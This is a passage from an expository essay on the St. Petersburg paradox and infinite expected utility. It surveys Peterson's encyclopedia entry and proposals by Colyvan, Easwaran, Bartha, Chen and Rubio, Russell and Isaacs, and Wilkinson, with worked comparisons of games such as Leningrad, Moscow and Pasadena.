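Leningrad's bonus now always coincides with one of Leningradskij's, so those two cancel. The only negative difference is 4 units, with probability 1/8. Colyvan's sum is therefore −1/2 + ∞ + 1/2, which is plus infinity when added in any order.

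No other rearrangement can favour Leningrad. Whenever the sum is defined, it equals the area between two curves, one for each game, that show the chance of winning at least a given amount. The curves depend only on the payoffs and their probabilities, so every rearrangement that gives an answer gives the same one.

Easwaran's theory can produce this ranking without an infinite sum. Under conditions he sets out, rearranging prizes and then applying dominance is equivalent to stochastic dominance, which Leningradskij narrowly fails. But Easwaran also lets the player trade a gain in one state for an equal loss in another of the same probability. Moving 4 units of Leningradskij's winnings from flip 3 to the heads half of flip 2 removes the only state in which it pays less than the other game. It then pays the same everywhere except in the tails half of flip 2, where it pays at least 2 units more.

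His basic rule requires Leningradskij to be better in every state, because the looser form of dominance can conflict with some rearrangements. So the player makes a few more trades. The other states have a total probability of 7/8, which divides into seven portions of 1/8. Giving each portion 0.2 units takes 1.4 units from the tails half, which is still at least 0.6 ahead. Leningradskij is now better in every state. This explains the preference much better than the long-run average does, because it concerns a single play and uses only finite trades. However, it doesn't avoid the demand for large payments.

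### The price of that assumption

In *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables* (2009), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that the assumption behind the rearrangement has unwelcome consequences when utility is unbounded. Let X be the winnings from an ordinary St. Petersburg game, and let an independent fair coin determine what two further games pay.

| Extra coin | Game A | Game B | A and B together |
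|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 2X | 2X + 2 |
| Tails | 2X | 2 | 2X + 2 |

Game A pays 2 units with probability 1/2. Otherwise it pays double the winnings of a St. Petersburg game, so it pays 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The original game has the same chances, and so does B. On the assumption, A, B and X are equally good. Yet A and B together always pay 2 units more than twice what X pays.

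This becomes a contradiction if one adds the plausible principle that the difference between two equally good gambles is worth nothing. A − X and X − B are then both worth nothing, so they are equally good, and the difference between them must also be worth nothing. But that difference is A + B − 2X, which is 2 units for certain.

Anyone who rearranges the states must therefore give up the principle about differences. This is awkward for defenders of Colyvan's theory, which compares games by valuing the difference between them. They can still use the sum to rank games, but they can no longer treat it as the value of exchanging one game for the other. Easwaran avoids the contradiction because his theory permits only a finite number of equal trades and has no general principle about differences. He proves that the resulting rankings are consistent.

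The alternative is to reject the assumption that outcomes and their probabilities settle a gamble's value. Smith calls this assumption "evaluative compositionality" and asks whether rationality requires it. Without it, Colyvan's defender could say that the placement of a bonus matters, so two versions of the wheel game can deserve different treatment even though they offer identical chances. With games this simple, this claim is harder to believe than the failure of a principle about differences between infinitely valuable gambles.

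### Bartha's ratios

Bartha's theory of relative utilities replaces Colyvan's differences with ratios. To measure an option x, one chooses a second option y as a measuring stick and a base point z that is no better than either. The relative utility of x is

(u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z)).

If x, y and z have utilities 10, 20 and 0, this fraction is 1/2. When the utilities are infinite, the fraction is meaningless, so Bartha uses lotteries instead. Suppose a game called Petrograd+ pays two units more than St. Petersburg in every state. A lottery with an even chance of Petrograd+ or St. Petersburg adds an average of one unit to the St. Petersburg payoff, and Petrograd adds one unit for certain. If the player considers the lottery and Petrograd equally good, then the utility of Petrograd relative to Petrograd+, with St. Petersburg as the base, is 1/2.

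The method gives an attractive result for Peterson's pair when Leningradskij is the measuring stick and St. Petersburg is the base. A 50-50 gamble between these two games gives a 1/8 chance of the bonus, the same as Leningrad. The basic prize that comes with the bonus is 4 units in the gamble and 8 in Leningrad, but one of Easwaran's equal trades makes up the difference. Leningrad therefore has a relative utility of 1/2, which matches the intuition that it offers half as much of a bonus as Leningradskij.

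But this calculation uses Easwaran's trades to establish that the lottery and Leningrad are equally good. As Peterson describes it, Bartha's method converts a player's stated preferences between lotteries into numbers. It can neatly measure a preference for Leningradskij but can't justify it, and Peterson's complaint against Colyvan was that Colyvan's theory couldn't justify that preference.

Peterson also points out in his entry that two options can have the same relative utility although one is strictly better. For example, 1 unit and 2 units both have a relative utility of 0 when measured against the St. Petersburg game with nothing as the base, because any chance of playing the game, however small, is better than either sum. A person who looked only at relative utilities would have no reason to take the 2 units.

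In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek (2016) replied to Bartha in the same issue of *Mind*. They judged that relative expectation theory, which Colyvan had proposed, and relative utility theory each go some way towards solving the problems of games without a well-defined expected value, but that neither solves all of them.

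## Peterson's encyclopedia entry and the debate from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Peterson published an entry on the paradox in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and he has since revised it. The entry replaced one Robert Martin wrote in 1998.

Peterson's entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is mostly about the price of the original game. He asks whether a limit on utility, caution about risk or the finances of casinos could explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play, but none of these answers satisfies him. He argues that practical obstacles are no more a fault in decision theory than the lack of a babysitter is a fault in a film. He ends by suggesting that we might simply accept the strange result.

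To show that infinite value is at least conceivable, Martin imagines a cash machine that gives its owner any sum she types in, as often as she likes. It would be worth any price, because she could pay with the machine's own money. He thinks the coin game differs from the machine only in its probabilities, but that difference is large, because the machine's owner is sure to recover what she paid, while someone who pays a million for the coin game will almost certainly lose nearly all of it.

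Peterson discusses much of the same material but writes more about comparisons between games, and he is much less willing to accept the result.

### Three claims in conflict

Peterson first tries to turn the puzzle into a real contradiction. He lists three claims that he takes to be incompatible:

- The amount it is rational to pay for the game is higher than every finite amount of utility.
- The buyer knows that she will receive only a finite amount.
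- It is not rational to pay knowingly more for something than one will receive.

Most proposed solutions reject the claim about the price. The claim that the winnings are finite is the hardest to deny. The coin could in principle land tails forever, with probability zero, but the player would then win nothing, which is a finite amount. Hájek and Nover defend the high price, and Peterson guesses that they would give up the ban on knowingly overpaying.

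They may not have to, because their argument shows only that the game is worth any finite price. A buyer who pays a billion units may be foolish, but she is not knowingly overpaying, since she has about a 1 in 537 million chance of receiving more than that. The contradiction arises only if she hands over something worth more than every finite amount, and Peterson himself notes that nobody can do this if the only infinities are quantities that grow without ever being complete.

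He wants the game to have a fair price because someone loses without one. If every finite price is too low, the seller always receives too little. The contradiction therefore depends on the assumption that the game has a fair price.

### Whether anyone could offer the game

Peterson doubts that it matters whether the game is realistic, because people can evaluate an idealised gamble they will never face. He also thinks the practical obstacles are smaller than they look. The bank does not need an infinite reserve, because the debt is always finite and it can raise the money after the coin has landed. A central bank could give the player a blank cheque and create the money. Jeffrey objected that the resulting inflation would make the largest prizes nearly worthless. Peterson answers that one can take inflation into account when designing the game, since only the utility of the prizes matters.

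That answer works only if something could provide the utility. Printing money does not create more goods to buy, so his case depends on prizes such as extra days in Heaven.

Another objection is that a long game would outlast the player. Peterson imagines that someone flipped the coin yesterday and filmed it, with the second flip half an hour after the first, the third a quarter of an hour after that, and so on, so that infinitely many flips fit into one hour. This would eventually require the coin to spin faster than light, so he also offers a version in which a single dart thrown at a line from 0 to 1 decides the whole game. Landing in the first half of the line counts as heads on the first flip, landing in the next quarter as heads on the second, landing in the next eighth as heads on the third, and so on.

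### The Moscow game

Peterson's entry also contains a comparison that needs no bonus. The Moscow game pays the same prizes as the St. Petersburg game, but its coin lands heads with probability only 0.4. The game tends to last longer, so it tends to pay more. Its expected utility is

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 4 + 0.6^2 × 0.4 × 8 + ... = 0.8 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + ...).

The terms grow, so the sum is infinite, and expected utility can't rank Moscow above St. Petersburg. Colyvan's rule can't rank them either, because the same state has different probabilities in the two games. For example, the probability that heads first comes up on flip 3 is 0.144 in Moscow and 0.125 in St. Petersburg.

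Stochastic dominance does rank the Moscow game above the St. Petersburg game. A player wins at least 8 units if the first two flips are tails, which has probability 0.36 in Moscow and 0.25 in St. Petersburg. Moscow also gives a better chance of reaching each higher prize. Peterson objects that this ranking is fragile, because neither game would stochastically dominate the other if Moscow's prize on flip 100 were one unit smaller.

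The table shows that this is a mistake. Its middle column gives the chance that Moscow still reaches the original prize after the player loses one unit on that flip.

| Flip with the lowered prize | Moscow reaches the original prize | St. Petersburg reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1296 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 6.5 × 10^(-23) | 1.6 × 10^(-30) |

By flip 100 the Moscow player is so much more likely to still be in the game that taking one unit off the prize there does not change the ranking. Only reducing the prize on one of the first three flips breaks stochastic dominance, and those outcomes are not remote possibilities. Peterson's point still holds with a less biased coin. If heads has probability 0.497, the expected utility is still infinite, and taking one unit off the prize on flip 100 then does stop stochastic dominance from ranking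 the games.

### Pasadena and the problem of contagion

The last part of the entry is about the Pasadena game of Nover and Hájek. If the first heads comes on flip n, the prize is 2^n/n units, which the player wins when n is odd and pays when n is even. Adding the results in the order of the flips gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... = about 0.69.

Taking two losses after every gain halves the total, although every term still appears exactly once. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek imagine writing the payoffs on cards, one for each flip, then dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order. The game is the same, so it is hard to see why its value should depend on the order of the cards.

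*Putting Expectations in Order*, a reply to Nover and Hájek that Cambridge University Press published online in 2022, defends the opposite view, that decision theory should be sensitive to order. According to the paper, the problem with the Pasadena game is that the theory gives several conflicting verdicts rather than none.

In Peterson's version without chance, person number j in an infinite population has a utility of 1/j if j is odd and −1/j if j is even. The total utility depends on the order in which one counts the people. Long-run averages do not help because there is no gamble to repeat.

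Colyvan proposed in 2006 accepting that the Pasadena game has no expected utility. Peterson replies with an argument from Hájek and Smithson. Suppose you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and you give each dinner a tiny chance of leading to a Pasadena game. A tiny probability multiplied by an undefined value is still undefined, so neither dinner has an expected utility. If we allow such chances, the rule of maximising expected utility applies to almost no decision.

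Colyvan's rule avoids this problem when both dinners lead to the same Pasadena game in the same states, because subtracting one option's utilities from the other's removes the game and leaves an ordinary choice about food. But if pizza makes the game even slightly more likely, part of the game remains in the difference and the answer is undefined again. If the game is a St. Petersburg game instead, the choice has the same form as Peterson's pair from 2011. His example is therefore less artificial than it looks, since anyone who takes contagion seriously constantly has to compare different chances of infinitely valuable games.

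Peterson thinks that all these puzzles may need a single solution, and he ends by asking whether some entirely different principle should replace expected utility, but he doesn't propose one. He also writes that until recently no one had seriously questioned expected utility, which is too strong, since the economist Maurice Allais rejected it in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to expected utility, along with incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Most later work on infinite value is less radical than Peterson's suggestion. It keeps expected utility wherever the sums are finite and looks for a way to extend it.

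### More sizes of infinity

One way to extend it is to use a larger number system. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) use the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway described in the 1970s. These include all the real numbers and a vast range of infinite ones. The number ω is larger than every whole number, ω − 1 is smaller than ω, and ω/2 is smaller still. Subtraction is always defined, so ω − ω is 0.

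Suppose a gamble has a 0.9 chance of something infinitely good and a 0.1 chance of something equally bad. In standard arithmetic its expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. In surreal arithmetic it is 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω, so the gamble is better than one with even chances of the same outcomes, which is worth 0.

Chen and Rubio prove that a person whose preferences over a finite set of lotteries satisfy axioms close to the usual ones behaves as if she were maximising expected surreal utility. Their continuity axiom allows infinitely small probabilities, which answers the earlier case of $1, $2 and a prize of infinite value. If the three are worth 1, 2 and ω, a lottery that gives the infinite prize with probability 1/(ω − 1), and $1 otherwise, is exactly as good as $2.

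Peterson's two games are easy to compare if the bonus is a single prize worth ω. Leningradskij is then worth ω/4 − ω/8 = ω/8 more. But Chen and Rubio restrict their theory to finitely many states, so they can't calculate the value of a St. Petersburg game and would have to assume that the bonus is worth ω.

The hyperreal method of *Evaluating the Infinite* does produce a value. It adds up the contributions of all prizes up to some size N, lets N grow, and treats the sequence of running totals as one infinite number. For the St. Petersburg game, the total up to N is about log2 N, so the game is worth about log2 ω. By the same method, Leningradskij leads by about (log2 ω)/8, which closely resembles its average lead of (log2 N)/8 over N plays.

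The size of these numbers depends on a convention about how to add the terms. Adding flip by flip gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ω for the St. Petersburg game, which is vastly more than the log2 ω from adding by size of prize. The paper acknowledges this and adopts the order by size.

### A game with no right price

Russell and Isaacs think that no choice of numbers will work. In the published version of their paper, from 2021, they argue that no sure outcome could be exactly as good as the St. Petersburg game. Such an outcome would have to be worth more than every finite amount, because the game is. But it would then be better than anything the game can pay, so anyone who swapped it for the game would be certain to lose, which makes it better than the game. Finite amounts are all worse than the game, and a larger number system only adds outcomes that are better than it.

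They name Chen and Rubio's theory as an example of what this rules out. Chen and Rubio hoped that later work would extend their theory to infinitely many states, but the argument implies that it cannot be extended to the St. Petersburg game without giving up dominance.

The argument is also a problem for the hyperreal method. An endless life might contain one unit of utility on each of days 4, 16, 64 and so on, and none on other days. The method of *Evaluating the Infinite* gives this life a value of about half of log2 ω, which makes the St. Petersburg game worth twice as much. But the life is infinitely good and every prize in the game is finite, so someone who gave up the life for the game would be worse off however the coin landed.

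People can still rank games against each other. Russell and Isaacs mention Colyvan, Easwaran, and Vallentyne and Lauwers among the alternatives that their argument about prices doesn't rule out, and Peterson asked only which of two games is better. Numbers can also represent such a ranking if they don't have to match the worth of any sure outcome. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) contains a theorem that a complete ranking of gambles is coherent exactly when it can be represented by expectations in some ordered number system that extends the reals. But this doesn't help to justify a preference for Leningradskij, because the theorem applies equally to a coherent ranking that puts Leningrad first.

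Russell and Isaacs also show that a player can lose money because her preferences change when she learns a result. In their example, Lin spends $50 travelling to swap her ticket for a stranger's ticket plus $100. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket won $16, so she keeps her own and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same after any other result.

To avoid such losses, they require that there be no endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. This rules out the prizes of the St. Petersburg game without imposing a finite ceiling on utility. In their example, Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and always prefers the option with the greater chance of the aquarium. Her preferences are stable because there are only a few outcomes, which cannot form such an endless series.

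This means that if the bonus in Peterson's pair is one infinitely good prize, as in the surreal version, a 1/4 chance of it is better than a 1/8 chance, and a rational person can prefer the larger chance. But a rational person could not value the original bonus as Peterson assumes, even though it always pays a finite amount.

### When the future has no expected value

Wilkinson keeps the unbounded values and looks for a stronger rule. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Wilkinson argued that the problem affects ordinary moral choices, at least for people who hold that lives count equally whenever they occur, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in those lives, and that we should maximise expected value.

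The quick argument is contagion. Somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with lives at stake, and any chance of that leaves the value of the future undefined. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this, because we may know that nobody ever will. He prefers a model in which humanity spreads to many distant settlements, each with its own chance of founding another and its own chance of dying out. If they found new settlements at least as fast as they die out, the total amount of future life has no finite average. That life might also be good or bad overall. He simplifies the result to what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

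a / (b + |v|^(3/2)),

where a and b are positive constants. The good outcomes contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones minus infinity.

Wilkinson needs only a nonzero chance that the settlement model is right. A critic could reply with Wilkinson's own doubt about the Pasadena game, that we needn't give every conceivable probability distribution some chance of being correct. But the settlement model describes a mechanism that might actually operate, so it is harder to dismiss than a stranger's offer of a coin-toss game.

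One way to avoid the problem is to make utility rise more slowly than value. Wilkinson suggests the square root, which was also one of Cramér's proposals. A cube root would work here, but the square root is not quite enough, because the good half of the Aquila game still contributes an infinite amount, though the sum grows very slowly.

Wilkinson would rather keep risk neutrality, so he tests extensions of expected value on five choices. In the simplest, a person chooses between two breakfast cereals that make no difference to the distant future. In the others, she saves a life now, makes future lives more likely to be good, makes human survival more likely, or does several of these at once.

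Weak expected value fails in all five, because the average over repeated plays of the Aquila game never converges. The average becomes more spread out roughly in proportion to the number of plays, so the failure is worse than Wilkinson suggests when he describes the average as remaining as spread out as a single play.

Colyvan's theory does better in a form that ignores states. This version lists each option's possible results from worst to best, compares the results at the same position in the two lists, such as the two medians, and adds up the differences, weighted by probability. It handles the cereals, the life saved now and the better future lives, but fails when the options differ in the probability of survival. Making an Aquila game more likely improves the best results and worsens the worst, both by an infinite amount, so the total difference is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

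Wilkinson's solution, Invariant Value Theory*, is to trim the same small fraction of probability off both ends of the distribution before adding up, which leaves a finite total, and then take the limit of the total as the trimmed fraction shrinks to zero. The Aquila game itself has a value of 0 because its gains and losses balance at every stage. Applied to the differences between options, the method ranks the options in all five cases.

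Wilkinson does not discuss Peterson's games, but his method ranks them. The table lines up their results from worst to best.

| Position, worst to best | Leningradskij | Leningrad | Difference × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | 6 | 4 | +1/4 |
| 5/8 to 3/4 | 8 | 4 | +1/2 |
| 3/4 to 13/16 | 8 | 10 | −1/8 |
| 13/16 to 29/32 | 12, then 16 | 12, then 16 | 0 |
| 29/32 to 59/64 | 20 | 16 | +1/16 |

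Leningradskij is 11/16 of a unit ahead by this point and never falls behind again. Each further doubling of the prizes adds nearly 1/8 of a unit to its lead, which grows without limit as one trims less from the top, so Leningradskij is the better game.

Because the only loss is 1/8 of a unit, the version of Colyvan's theory that lines up results from worst to best gives the same answer without trimming. Peterson's objection therefore applies to Colyvan's original rule, which compares the games state by state, but not to this later version. The later version also ranks Petrograd one unit above St. Petersburg when the games use separate coins. But it assumes that only the payoffs and their probabilities matter, which leads to the problems that Seidenfeld and his colleagues identified.

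Invariant Value Theory*, like Buchak's theory, conflicts with the independence axiom. Wilkinson answers that any theory that satisfies the axiom in these cases must violate some other very plausible condition. The trimming may also seem arbitrary, since one could trim the top twice as fast as the bottom. He replies that only equal trimming gives every symmetric gamble the value at its centre. This dispute does not affect Peterson's pair, because the worst results are finite and the speed of trimming makes no difference.

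The theory also has the extreme implication that, if the future is like an Aquila game tilted towards good outcomes, any increase in the probability of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson calls this surprising and suspects that no faithful extension of expected value can avoid it. The same implication holds for a Leningrad player who can exchange her game for Leningradskij.
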